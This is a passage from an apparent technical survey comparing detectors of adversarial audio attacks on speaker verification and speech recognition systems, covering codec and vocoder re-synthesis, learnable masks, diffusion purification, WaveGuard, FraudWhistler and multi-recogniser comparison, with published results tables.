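Part of this range probably reflects how heavily each codec compressed the speech. The EnCodec variant used two codebooks and 1.5 kilobits per second, the AcademiCodec variants used four codebooks and 2 or 3 kilobits per second, and the 16-kilohertz version of DAC used twelve codebooks and 6 kilobits per second. With very few bits, a codec damages genuine voices as well as perturbations, so the distributions of score variation for genuine and adversarial speech overlap, as they did for EnCodec. Bit rate cannot explain the whole range, because AudioDec used 6.4 kilobits per second and still detected only about half of the attacks.

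EnCodec's bad result may be due more to its setting than to the codec itself. The same paper quotes the 2023 ensemble study, in which EnCodec detected 95.90% of attacks of size 15 at a 1% false alarm rate. In the codec comparison, it detected 31.83% of attacks of size 10 at the same rate. The difference in attack size can hardly explain this gap, because DAC's detection rate changed by less than two percentage points between those sizes.

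The codec and vocoder studies report the same verification EERs without re-synthesis, so their results are directly comparable. For attacks of size 10, they were:

| Re-synthesis | Verification EER, genuine speech | Verification EER, attacked speech | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 90.57% | – |
| Griffin–Lim, linear spectrogram | 3.93% | 66.73% | 44.72% |
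| Griffin–Lim, mel spectrogram | 3.81% | 49.76% | 59.66% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.39% | 52.20% | 88.60% |
| FunCodec, best variant | 3.45% | 50.97% | 92.39% |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 3.32% | 29.31% | 95.23% |

DAC had the highest detection rate, as expected, since it changed decisions on genuine speech least and repaired attacked recordings best. (The paper gives this rate as 95.73% in one place and 95.23% in another.) FunCodec detected more attacks than Parallel WaveGAN despite a slightly higher EER on genuine speech. The EER reflects only score changes that affect decisions, so it is a rough measure of how far genuine scores move.

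DAC improved most on the vocoder in the conditions where the vocoder detected the fewest attacks. For attacks of size 5 at 0.1% false alarms, the vocoder detected 68.58% and DAC detected 83.29%. DAC also did better than the 2023 ensemble, which combines several transforms, detecting 99.32% of attacks of size 15 at 1% false alarms, compared with 98.63% for the ensemble. The paper calls this a large margin. The difference is only 0.69 percentage points, but DAC missed about half as many attacks.

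These results come from one attack algorithm and one verification system. Chen and colleagues also selected DAC from 15 codecs by its detection rate on BIM attacks, so its lead may be partly specific to BIM. A defender choosing a codec without seeing any attacks cannot just pick the one that changes genuine scores least, because a transform that left the audio unchanged would meet that criterion and detect no attacks.

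### Masks

Masking can avoid this problem because the defender can measure how much of a recording the mask removes. The best mask removes as much as possible while barely changing the similarity scores of genuine speech, so the defender can find it using genuine speech alone. The approach assumes that a perturbation is spread fairly evenly over the recording's frequencies and frames, while information about the speaker is concentrated in a few of them. Deleting the rest should remove most of the perturbation and little of the information about the speaker.

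The first detector of this kind, MLFB, masks the acoustic features that the verification network receives. One version deletes the highest frequencies, and the other deletes every value that differs little from its neighbour at the next frequency. Chen and colleagues, who developed LMD from this method, point out that its settings depend on how many features the verification system uses and that it may fail when there are few. They also point out that the two deletion rules are human guesses.

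Their first improvement, called MCS, applies the same two rules to the complex spectrogram, which contains both the energy and the phase at each frequency and moment. The defender can therefore convert the masked spectrogram back into a waveform and give it to any verification system. The high-frequency version deletes everything above a cutoff, which the automatic search on genuine speech described earlier set at roughly 5.5 kilohertz for one verification system and 4.3 kilohertz for the other.

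LMD, the learnable mask detector, replaces the rules with a neural network that produces a separate mask $M$ for each recording. Each entry of the mask says how much of one point in the spectrogram to keep, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|M\|_1 + \lambda_s \max(0, |s - s'| - m) + \lambda_b \|M \odot (1 - M)\|_2^2$$

- **Size of the mask:** $\|M\|_1$ adds up all the entries, so the network lowers this term by deleting more of the recording.
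- **Score variation:** the middle term penalises changes in the similarity score, but only beyond a tolerance $m$, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. A change of 0.03 costs nothing, and a change of 0.12 costs 0.07.
- **Binary penalty:** $M \odot (1 - M)$ multiplies each entry by one minus itself. The product is zero for entries of 0 or 1 and largest for 0.5, so this term pushes the network to keep or delete each point completely.

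The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_b$ set the balance between the terms. With $\lambda_b = 15$, the network learns a nearly binary mask, and with $\lambda_b = 0$ it learns a soft mask that can weaken parts of the recording without removing them. In one pictured example, the soft mask removed most of the quiet regions, while the binary mask also thinned out what remained.

LMD's training objective includes the score variation that the detector later measures. This is an advantage over a vocoder, whose training targets natural-sounding speech and affects score variation only indirectly. However, the defender must train a network for each verification system using that system's gradients, whereas a vocoder or codec works with any system that returns a score. LMD was also trained only on pairs of recordings from the same speaker, so its training does not directly keep scores stable for genuine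 impostor trials.

Random masking detects many attacks. Before training, LMD's network produced arbitrary masks, and the detector's EER on BIM attacks was about 16%. This supports the assumption behind the method, since even masks made with no knowledge of speech changed the scores of attacks more than those of genuine recordings. Training reduced the EER to between 5% and 8%, with most of the improvement in the first 20,000 of 30,000 steps.

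### The LMD comparison

Chen and colleagues tested their detectors against 12 attackers on two verification systems, ECAPA-TDNN and Fast-ResNet34. Each attacker used one of three algorithms (BIM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner), had white-box or black-box access, and aimed either to impersonate someone or to evade recognition. The researchers tried each algorithm at six strengths. They attacked 1,000 trials, half with the same speaker in both recordings and half with different speakers.

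This test is harder and more informative than the vocoder study for two reasons. The researchers added white noise to the genuine recordings at the same level as the perturbations, so a detector could not succeed by recognising noise. After computing each attack, they also replaced the enrolled recording with another from the same speaker, because an attacker will rarely have the exact recording that a bank has stored.

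The detectors had the following EERs for white-box attacks on ECAPA-TDNN. The number of BIM steps also sets the limit on the perturbation's size, so more steps mean a larger perturbation. The margin of a Carlini–Wagner attack is how far beyond the acceptance threshold the attack is meant to push the score.

| Detector | BIM, 5 steps | BIM, 50 steps | BIM, 200 steps | Carlini–Wagner, margin 0 | Carlini–Wagner, margin 0.5 |
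|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS, high frequencies | 24.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% | 3.0% |
| MCS, small differences | 15.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| Griffin–Lim, mel spectrogram | 28.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 26.4% | 1.4% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 11.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| LMD, nearly binary mask | 16.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| LMD, soft mask | 7.7% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

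The soft mask was the best detector for the faintest attacks, and the nearly binary mask was best for most of the stronger ones. A defender who doesn't know which strength to expect would have to choose one or run both.

The paper's abstract is broadly right that LMD outperforms five earlier methods on EER, but Parallel WaveGAN did better at the low false alarm rates an operator would need. On a mixture of BIM attacks of all six strengths against ECAPA-TDNN, Parallel WaveGAN detected 93.15% at 1% false alarms, compared with 91.07% for the nearly binary mask and 90.72% for the soft one. At 0.1% false alarms, the detection rates were 88.80%, 88.37% and 82.35%. Parallel WaveGAN also led at every false alarm rate on Fast-ResNet34. The study did not include codecs, which came later, and the codec study did not include LMD, so there is no direct comparison between DAC and a learned mask.

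The soft mask's results on strong attacks resemble those of the Gaussian filter. Its detection EER was lowest at 20 BIM steps, at 3.0%, and then rose with every increase in strength, reaching 13.6% on Fast-ResNet34 at 200 steps. Here the study has evidence for the suggested explanation, that strong perturbations pass through almost intact and so their scores change too little. At 200 steps, BIM raised the EER of ECAPA-TDNN to 100%. The soft mask lowered this only to 97.6%, whereas Parallel WaveGAN lowered it to 70.8% and the nearly binary mask to 30.0%.

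### Attacks that barely cross the threshold

The Carlini–Wagner attack makes it possible to study the opposite end of the range, because the attacker can set the final similarity score. For an impostor trial, the attack's penalty for failing is proportional to

$$\max(0, (\eta + \kappa) - s)$$

where $\eta$ is the verification system's acceptance threshold and $\kappa$ is the margin. The penalty disappears once the score reaches $\eta + \kappa$, so with $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops as soon as the system would accept the impostor.

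Detection depended heavily on the margin. For attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, the detectors' EERs were:

| Detector | Margin 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | 11.6% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| LMD, nearly binary mask | 14.5% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Score variation can reveal an attack only to the extent that the attack changed the score, and an impostor who already sounds like the customer needs to change it very little. Suppose an impostor's genuine recording scores 0.20 and the threshold is 0.30. An attack with no margin raises the score by 0.10. Even if re-synthesis removed the whole perturbation, the score would fall by only about 0.10, which is hardly more than some genuine scores change. An attack with a margin of 0.5 raises the score to 0.80, and removing the whole perturbation would lower it by 0.60.

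Stopping an attack exactly at the threshold seems to make evading the detector easy, since the attacker does not need to know which transform the defender uses, but the attack can then fail if anything lowers the score slightly, such as a difference between the stored recording and the one the attacker used. In the LMD study, many of the hard-to-detect recordings may have failed to fool the verification system for this reason. The detectors' EERs still include such failed attacks as errors when the detector misses them.

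Chen and colleagues checked how such failures affected the EER for BIM attacks. When they counted only the ten-step attacks that succeeded, the EER fell from 4.30% to 2.48% for Parallel WaveGAN and from 6.70% to 2.31% for the nearly binary mask. More than half of the mask's apparent disadvantage on weak attacks came from ones that failed. The team did not report the same check for Carlini–Wagner attacks, so the 11.6% at zero margin probably overstates the risk by an unknown amount.

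The detectors are still weak against attacks that succeed by a small margin. Perturbations computed on another model tend to cross the threshold only slightly when they succeed at all, and the detectors in the LMD study were much worse at finding them. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the attacks overshot the threshold. BIM keeps raising the score until it runs out of steps, even after the system would have accepted the impostor. The vocoder and codec studies both used BIM, so their high detection rates are partly due to attacks that overshot the threshold by much more than they needed to.

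### Diffusion models since 2025

Recent detectors use diffusion models as the transform. The defender adds random noise to the recording, and a trained network removes it step by step. Enough noise drowns out the perturbation, and the network has to fill in the lost detail from what it has learned about speech. *MDD* (mask diffusion detector, 2025) applies this to speaker verification. It measures how much the score changes between the original and denoised recordings and sets the threshold from clean data alone, as the vocoder detector does.

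*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares several purifiers, including diffusion models. Their main purpose is to clean recordings, but the paper also uses them as detectors by measuring how much each one changes the similarity score. The thresholds again come from clean trials. The paper reports that most of the purifiers detect 50-step PGD attacks well. An operator who already cleans every recording can therefore get a detector by computing one more similarity score.

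Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe how the amount of noise affects a perturbation. A diffusion model mixes a spectrogram $x_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$ according to

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ increases. If an attacked recording and its unattacked original receive the same noise, the noise cancels when one subtracts one from the other. What remains is the perturbation, multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$. At a noise level where $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, for example, the perturbation has half its former size, while the added noise has become much larger. The speech itself shrinks by the same factor, which is why the network must then reconstruct it, and why a high noise level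 also alters genuine recordings.

Kayhan and Yan's system protects deepfake detectors, which decide whether speech is synthetic, so its results do not transfer directly to speaker verification. An attacker who wants synthetic speech to pass as human always tries to raise the score for human speech, so Kayhan and Yan use the signed change $s - s'$ and look only for a drop. They purify each recording lightly, and if the score falls by more than a threshold, they purify the original more strongly before making the final decision. Light purification worked best for detection because heavier purification also changed the scores of unattacked recordings.

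Across three deepfake detectors and three white-box attacks, the check flagged between 90.0% and 94.4% of attacked recordings. It also flagged 5.1% and 2.1% of unattacked recordings for two of the detectors, and 23.9% for the third. A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that rejects flagged recordings, because it only leads to stronger cleaning. When the attacker included the check in the optimisation, the check flagged about a third of attacks on the two detectors tested.

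The check still depends partly on known attacks. Its threshold is $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score change on unattacked recordings. But Kayhan and Yan chose $\gamma$ and the noise levels by minimising errors on a development set that included the same three kinds of attack as the final test. The flag rates may therefore be better than a defender could expect against an unfamiliar attack.

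Diffusion is also slow. The light purification alone took 6 to 9 seconds per recording on a workstation graphics card, and every recording needs it, attacked or not. That delay would be awkward for a caller waiting for a bank to verify their voice.

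## Outputs that change when the recording is distorted

A detector can measure score variation only if the system returns a similarity score. Many speech systems return coarser output, such as a transcript, a command word or a speaker's name. The detector can still distort the recording, run the system again and check whether that output changes.

### Why a forced output is fragile

A classifier divides all possible recordings into regions, one for each output. Training on many voices and microphones makes it less sensitive to ordinary variation, so a clear recording of "left" usually lies far enough inside the region for "left" that a little noise doesn't change the output. An attacker who wants a faint perturbation moves the recording just across a boundary, so another small change can move it back.

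Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, express this as a formula. Let $C(x)$ be the output for a recording $x$, and let $\delta^*$ be the smallest perturbation that changes it. Undoing even a tiny share $\mu$ of the perturbation then restores the original output:

$$C(x + (1-\mu)\delta^*) = C(x)$$

The smallest perturbation that changes the output, $\delta^*$, moves the recording only as far as the decision boundary, because if it went further, a smaller perturbation would have been enough. Real attacks only approximate $\delta^*$, so they usually end up slightly past the boundary.

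The defender has to distort the recording without knowing the direction of $\delta^*$. If the boundary were flat, random noise would push an attacked input back across it only about half the time. Morimoto and colleagues tested noise on images, making 25 noisy copies of each attacked image and taking the most common label. At the best noise level, this restored the original label for between 80% and nearly 100% of BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks, depending on the image collection. Those attacked images apparently lay in narrow regions mostly surrounded by inputs with the original label. Noise worked badly against LocalSearch, a black-box attack that does not look for a point close to the boundary, and restored at most 42% of the labels.

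A transcript can also change only partly. To spell out a whole sentence, the attack has to control many of the recogniser's frames. If a distortion breaks that control in a few frames, it garbles the sentence, even if parts remain intact.

The same reasoning predicts false alarms, because a mumbled command that the system only just recognises also lies near a boundary.

### Compression, filtering and votes

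In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tested the simplest version of the idea on a network that recognises single spoken commands. They distorted each recording and flagged it if the recognised word changed. This rule needs no threshold or training.

Four of the six distortions compressed the recording with MP3, AAC, Speex or Opus. MP3 and AAC are common formats for music, while Speex and Opus compress speech for internet calls. The fifth distortion was a band-pass filter, which removed frequencies above and below the range of speech. The sixth shifted the sound off-centre between two stereo channels and lengthened it by 1%.

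The attacks came from a black-box genetic algorithm, which made 20 adversarial recordings for every pair of different words among ten commands, or 1,800 in all. The paper gives precision and recall, but its tests contained equal numbers of genuine and adversarial recordings, so the false alarm rates follow from these figures:

| Rule for flagging a recording | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
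| Band-pass filter changes the word | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| MP3 changes the word | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC changes the word | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus changes the word | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Shifting and lengthening change the word | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Speex changes the word | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| At least three of the six change the word | 88.1% | 3.6% |
| At least two of the six change the word | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Requiring three votes detected about as many attacks as Speex alone, with roughly 40% fewer false alarms. Rajaratnam and colleagues chose this rule without using adversarial recordings, but they chose the two-vote rule by trying different thresholds on 900 attacked and 900 genuine recordings. They also trained decision-tree classifiers on the network's output probabilities. The classifiers detected up to 94.4% of attacks, but with false alarm rates above 12%.

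A defender who counts votes has little control over the false alarm rate because there are only six possible thresholds. The two in the table give rates far too high for a voice assistant if attacks are rare.

Attacks that escaped the two-vote rule tended to have lower-frequency perturbations. Undetected attacks raised a recording's average frequency by a mean of 988 Hz (standard deviation 464 Hz), compared with 1,176 Hz (standard deviation 590 Hz) for detected attacks, so the two groups overlap heavily. The tendency is plausible because codecs and filters that preserve speech also preserve perturbations in the same frequency range. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the perturbation in that range, although listeners would probably hear it more easily there.

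The false alarms were also more common among commands that the network misrecognised. The network recognised 92.7% of the genuine commands that passed the detector, but only 40.4% of those that the detector wrongly flagged. Together with the error rates, these figures imply that the detector flagged about 3% of the genuine commands that the network got right and about 35% of those it got wrong. Many of the false alarms would therefore do little harm, since the assistant would otherwise have carried out the wrong command. They also show that an unclear voice, like an attack, can make the network's output unstable.

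### WaveGuard: comparing two transcripts

Checking whether the output changed at all would be too strict for whole sentences, because distortion can easily cost a genuine transcript a letter. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, therefore measure how much the transcript changes, using the character error rate (CER):

$$\mathrm{CER}(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{EditDistance}(a,b)}{\max(\mathrm{length}(a),\,\mathrm{length}(b))}$$

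The recogniser transcribes both the recording $x$ and a distorted copy $g(x)$, and the detector flags the recording if the character error rate (CER) between the transcripts exceeds a threshold $t$. The CER is based on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcript into the other.

If distortion changes the transcript from "how is the weather" to "how is the wether", for example, the CER is 1/18, or about 0.06. In the paper's illustration of an attack, the recogniser transcribes the original as "browse to evil dot com" and the distorted copy as "how is the weather", for a CER of 0.72.

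Hussain and colleagues compared five distortions, three of which are general ways of degrading audio. Quantisation rounds every sample to one of 64 levels. Down-sampling keeps 6,000 samples per second instead of 16,000 and fills the gaps by interpolation. Filtering weakens all frequencies above 1.5 times the typical centre of the recording's frequencies or below a tenth of it.

The other two rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech. One re-synthesises it from a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), models each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 samples before it plus a remainder:

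$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\,x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The weights $a_k$ describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract during a 25-millisecond window. LPC keeps the weights and replaces the remainder $e(n)$ with random noise, so a perturbation survives only if it changes the weights.

Each distortion has a setting that controls how much detail it removes, with the same trade-off as in re-synthesis. The mel spectrogram worked with a wide range of band counts, perhaps because estimating the phase disturbs the perturbation however many bands are used.

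The researchers tested four attacks on 100 English recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection:

- the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, which always succeeded
- an attack on Google's Lingvo recogniser that hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds, which also always succeeded
- a more robust version of the Lingvo attack, computed with simulated room acoustics, which succeeded 47% of the time
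- a universal perturbation that garbles any recording for DeepSpeech, without a chosen target sentence, which succeeded 81% of the time

The share of recordings that the detector classified correctly, with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial recordings, was:

| Distortion | Carlini–Wagner | Hidden | Robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
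| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| LPC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The universal perturbation was the hardest to detect because it has no target sentence for distortion to remove. In one example, the genuine transcript was "why didn't i call you back" and the attacked one was "there ae little ied ne callyuack". These share some letters, so the character error rate (CER) between the transcripts before and after distortion stays moderate even if distortion removes the attack completely. The universal attack is also less useful to an attacker who wants to give a command.

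A targeted sentence from the robust attack can survive distortion. In one example, the target was "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and the transcript after quantisation was "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two differ by six edits over 43 characters, a CER of 0.14. This is below the 0.26 threshold for quantisation on Lingvo, so that detector would have missed the attack. The other four distortions thoroughly garbled the command.

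Making the perturbation louder did not help an attacker who was unaware of the detector. Hussain and colleagues took perturbations computed on the unprotected DeepSpeech and amplified them until they were only 5.4 decibels quieter than the speech. The mel spectrogram and LPC detectors still classified at least 97% of recordings correctly. With some re-synthesis methods, strong attacks on speaker verification kept their similarity scores and escaped detection. A target sentence seems harder to preserve than a similarity score, since the transcripts of Hussain and colleagues' loud recordings never came close to the target after distortion.

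The WaveGuard researchers used adversarial recordings to tune both the distortions and the thresholds. They chose the strength of four of the five distortions using the AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack. They picked each threshold for the highest accuracy on separate sets of genuine and attacked recordings, which gave values between 0.26 and 0.48. A defender could instead set the threshold from genuine speech alone. This would probably make little difference for most targeted attacks, because distortion tends to leave genuine transcripts nearly intact and to replace most of the attacker's sentence.

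The false alarm rate in ordinary use is less certain. The paper reports a false alarm rate of zero, with very high detection of the two attacks that always succeeded, but it measured that rate on only 100 genuine recordings. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of genuine recordings would have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 100.

WaveGuard also has to transcribe every recording twice. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds per recording, and the distortions took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds. An operator with enough computing power can run the two transcriptions in parallel, so only the distortion adds a delay.

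### FraudWhistler: several distortions and a learned boundary

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies several distortions to each recording and learns from genuine speech how the speaker recognition system's outputs normally vary. The detector protects speaker verification as well as closed-set and open-set identification. Closed-set identification picks the most similar enrolled speaker, while open-set identification can also answer that the voice belongs to none of them.

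They first measured how much more each of 15 distortions lowered the similarity scores of PGD attacks than those of genuine recordings. The difference was largest for white noise (0.68, where scores run from −1 to 1) and smallest for clipping the loudest parts (0.07). They dropped the distortions that were slow or that an attacker could easily anticipate. Griffin–Lim re-synthesis, for example, took about 300 times as long as scoring the recording.

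The finished detector works in five steps:

1. The speaker recognition system scores the original recording, which gives a reference score $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
2. The detector makes distorted copies with six methods: white noise, rounding of samples, audio compression, simulated room echo, deletion of short stretches of time, and deletion of frequency bands. It uses noise and rounding at two strengths each, so there are eight copies.
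3. The system scores every copy, and the detector subtracts the reference score to get eight differences $d_i = s_i - s_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
4. The detector adds the mean, maximum, range and variance of these differences. For noise and rounding, it also calculates how far the two strengths disagree.
5. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) decides whether the resulting list of numbers looks like genuine speech.

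A one-class SVM treats each list of numbers as a point in space and learns a boundary around the region where most points from genuine recordings lie. It flags any recording whose point falls outside. The kernel used here lets the boundary curve and follow relationships between the numbers. The SVM might therefore flag a recording whose score falls sharply under faint rounding but hardly at all under heavy noise, even if each change would be normal by itself.

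Wang and colleagues trained the SVM on 700 genuine trials, 70 from each of ten speakers in VCTK, a collection of recordings of people reading newspaper sentences. For each of the three tasks, they tested it on 300 genuine trials and 500 attacks. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, an attack that hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds, and a universal perturbation.

The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7% is not a detection rate. It also counts attacks that the detector missed but that failed to fool the speaker recognition system. The reported figures allow a fairer calculation, the detection rate among attacks that would have succeeded without a detector. In the following table, the two columns on successful attacks come from this calculation:

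| Task | All attacks detected | Successful attacks detected | Genuine trials rejected | WaveGuard: successful attacks detected | WaveGuard: genuine trials rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 87.8% | 97.1% | 5.7% | 76.7% | 8.0% |
| Closed-set identification | 86.2% | 100% | 5.7% | 88.0% | 4.0% |
| Open-set identification | 94.0% | 98.1% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 5.3% |

FraudWhistler missed few dangerous attacks, and it beat WaveGuard by the most on the hidden and universal perturbations. WaveGuard's designers built it for transcripts, so this comparison tests it outside its intended use. But FraudWhistler also rejected about one in 16 genuine trials, and the study doesn't report detection rates at the lower false alarm rates a bank would need.

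The false alarm rate may be higher for new customers. The genuine test recordings came from the same ten speakers as the training recordings, so the SVM had learned how these voices respond to distortion. The test also included no trials comparing one person's unmodified voice with another person's enrolment.

Similarity scores were essential for verification. When the SVM's only input was whether each decision had changed, the detector accepted 31.1% of genuine trials. The heavier noise was almost as loud as the speech, so it probably made the system reject many rightful users. Comparing decisions worked better in closed-set identification, where the detector accepted 87.2% of genuine trials and detected 83.6% of attacks.

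FraudWhistler is attack-independent in its training, since the SVM learns only from genuine speech. But the choice of distortions and their settings depended on PGD attacks, which also appear in the test. The good results on the hidden and universal perturbations suggest that this choice was not too specific to PGD.

The detector's reported computing time is misleadingly low. Wang and colleagues write that it adds 3.4 milliseconds to a speaker recognition run of 178.6 milliseconds, but this includes only making the copies and classifying the result. Scoring eight copies one after another would add about 1.4 seconds.

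### FraudWhistler with loudspeakers and phones

The researchers also played 3,000 adversarial recordings through a portable loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones in a 6 by 7 metre room. They varied the distance, the background noise and the phone. FraudWhistler's robust accuracy, the same measure as the headline 98.7%, was at least 97% at every distance and above 96% on every phone. It varied by at most 3 percentage points between phones, compared with 10 for WaveGuard.

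Playback also destroys attacks, so these figures don't measure the detector's effect alone. With background noise at 60 decibels, roughly the level of a conversation, the speaker recognition system already reached a robust accuracy of at least 95% without any detector. The quieter 40-decibel setting is more informative because more attacks survived. FraudWhistler still scored above 98% there.

A larger gap is that the researchers played only adversarial recordings. Echo, loudspeaker distortion and background noise could move any recording outside the range that the SVM learned from clean speech. A detector that flagged everything it received through a loudspeaker would score 100% in this test. To measure the false alarm rate, the researchers would also need genuine speech from the same room and phones.

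Wang and colleagues also tested whether an SVM fitted with one speaker recognition network would work with another. An SVM fitted with ECAPA-TDNN had a robust accuracy above 94% on all three networks tested. One fitted with GE2E, a weaker network, stayed below 90% on all of them, including GE2E itself. The SVM's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the network that supplies its training scores.

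### Attacking the recording again

A defender can attack a recording instead of distorting it blindly, and measure how much it has to change before the output does. The change should be large for a genuine recording but small for one that an attacker has just pushed across a decision boundary, since that recording only has to cross back.

Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (2020), tried this with ten command words and DeepSpeech. They attacked each incoming recording with either the genetic algorithm or the Carlini–Wagner method and described the change with six numbers, three from the waveform and three from its acoustic features. A decision tree then used these numbers to classify the recording as genuine or adversarial.

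When the defender used the genetic algorithm, the tree correctly classified 99.8% of genuine and 99.9% of adversarial recordings, whichever of the two methods the attacker had used. The results were slightly worse when the defender used Carlini–Wagner. When both used Carlini–Wagner, the tree wrongly flagged 5.8% of genuine recordings.

This detector is attack-dependent because Worzyk and colleagues trained the tree on labelled examples of both attacks. Their evaluation was also lenient because they made 112,500 examples from about 1,750 original recordings and split them at random, so nearly every test example closely resembled some of the training data.

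The tree also probably did not rely on distance to the boundary. The researchers pushed each adversarial recording towards all nine other words, only one of which was the original. If an attacker has turned "left" into "go", a small change is enough to get back to "left", but reaching "down" should take about as large a change as it would from the genuine recording. The tree still classified almost every case correctly.

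One of the six numbers may give the tree an easier clue, because it compares how many samples differ from zero before and after the defender's attack. A first perturbation fills in moments of complete digital silence, leaving few for a second one to fill. If the tree used this clue, a little background noise in genuine recordings could cause it to misclassify them.

A defender without examples of attacks can record how many steps it takes to change the output for genuine inputs, then flag inputs that need unusually few. A²D (short for "attack as defence"), an earlier detector that Morimoto and colleagues tested on images, can do this by measuring how many standard deviations the number of steps is from the normal value. With BIM as the defender's attack, A²D detected 94.0% to 99.9% of attacks on three image collections, but it also flagged 12% to 14% of genuine images. Some genuine images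 lie close to a boundary, as do some genuine commands.

Morimoto's team instead use the second attack to recover the original label after another detector has flagged an input. They lower the network's confidence in its current label until the label changes. In their image experiments, undoing a BIM attack with BIM took a perturbation at least 150 times smaller than the attacker's, as the theory predicts.

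In another test, on 1,000 spoken commands and a network called BC-ResNet-8, the method restored the correct word for at least 97.9% of recordings under each of five white-box attacks. This supports the idea that attacked speech lies close to its original output. It does not measure detection, because the experiment included no genuine recordings and so cannot show how much further they would have had to move before their output changed.

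An attacker can weaken this check by going well past the boundary. FGSM takes one large step and often overshoots. In the image experiments, a version of A²D that uses a black-box attack detected 96.1% of BIM attacks on one collection but only 52.4% of FGSM attacks. Score variation instead misses attacks that barely cross the acceptance threshold. A defender of a speaker verification system might therefore gain from using both, but would then have to run both a full attack and a re-synthesis on every recording.

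## Disagreement between two models

A defender can also run a recording through a second model without distorting it. Competent models should give similar outputs for genuine speech because they have learned the same task. But an attacker usually fits a perturbation to one model, so it may have little effect on another.

An adversarial recording transfers if it also has its intended effect on a model other than the one used to compute it. Let $T$ be the share of successful targeted attacks on the first model that transfer to the second. When an attack transfers, both recognisers output the attacker's sentence, so their transcripts agree and the detector does not flag the recording. The detector can therefore catch at most $1 - T$ of these attacks. Untargeted attacks are less likely to evade detection this way, since two recognisers that both fail will often make different mistakes.

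Low transferability is necessary but not sufficient. Let $r$ be the words spoken, $a$ and $b$ the two transcripts, and $E$ the number of word edits between two texts. Then

$$|E(a,r) - E(b,r)| \le E(a,b) \le E(a,r) + E(b,r)$$

If each recogniser makes one error in a genuine ten-word sentence, the transcripts differ by at most two words. If an attack changes all ten words of the first transcript and the second recogniser still makes one error, the transcripts differ by at least nine. Genuine and attacked speech are harder to tell apart if the second recogniser is inaccurate or the attacker's sentence resembles the spoken one.

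### Several recognisers side by side

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) presents MVP-EARS, a detector that compares transcripts. The idea comes from software engineering, where independent teams each write a program for the same task so that the programs are unlikely to share a flaw.

The attacks targeted DeepSpeech 0.1.0. The researchers compared its transcriptions with those of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker's sentence was "a sight for sore eyes". Only the target output the attacker's sentence. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 output "I wish you live", and the two commercial systems transcribed the original correctly.

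MVP-EARS first converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds count as close. It then computes the Jaro–Winkler similarity:

$$J = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{m}{|a|} + \frac{m}{|b|} + \frac{m-t}{m}\right), \qquad JW = J + 0.1\,\ell\,(1-J)$$

Here $m$ is the number of characters that match at roughly the same position in both texts, $t$ is half the number of matched characters that are out of order, and $\ell$ is the number of identical characters at the start, up to four. Identical texts score 1, and the detector flags a recording when the similarity is too low.

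The test used 2,400 genuine recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 2,400 attacks. Of these, 1,800 were white-box Carlini–Wagner attacks and 600 were black-box attacks that each inserted a two-word phrase. Zeng and colleagues set a separate threshold for each second recogniser using genuine speech alone, aiming for fewer than 5% false alarms:

| Second recogniser | Similarity threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
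|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 0.88 | 4.13% | 100% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 0.82 | 4.75% | 99.83% |
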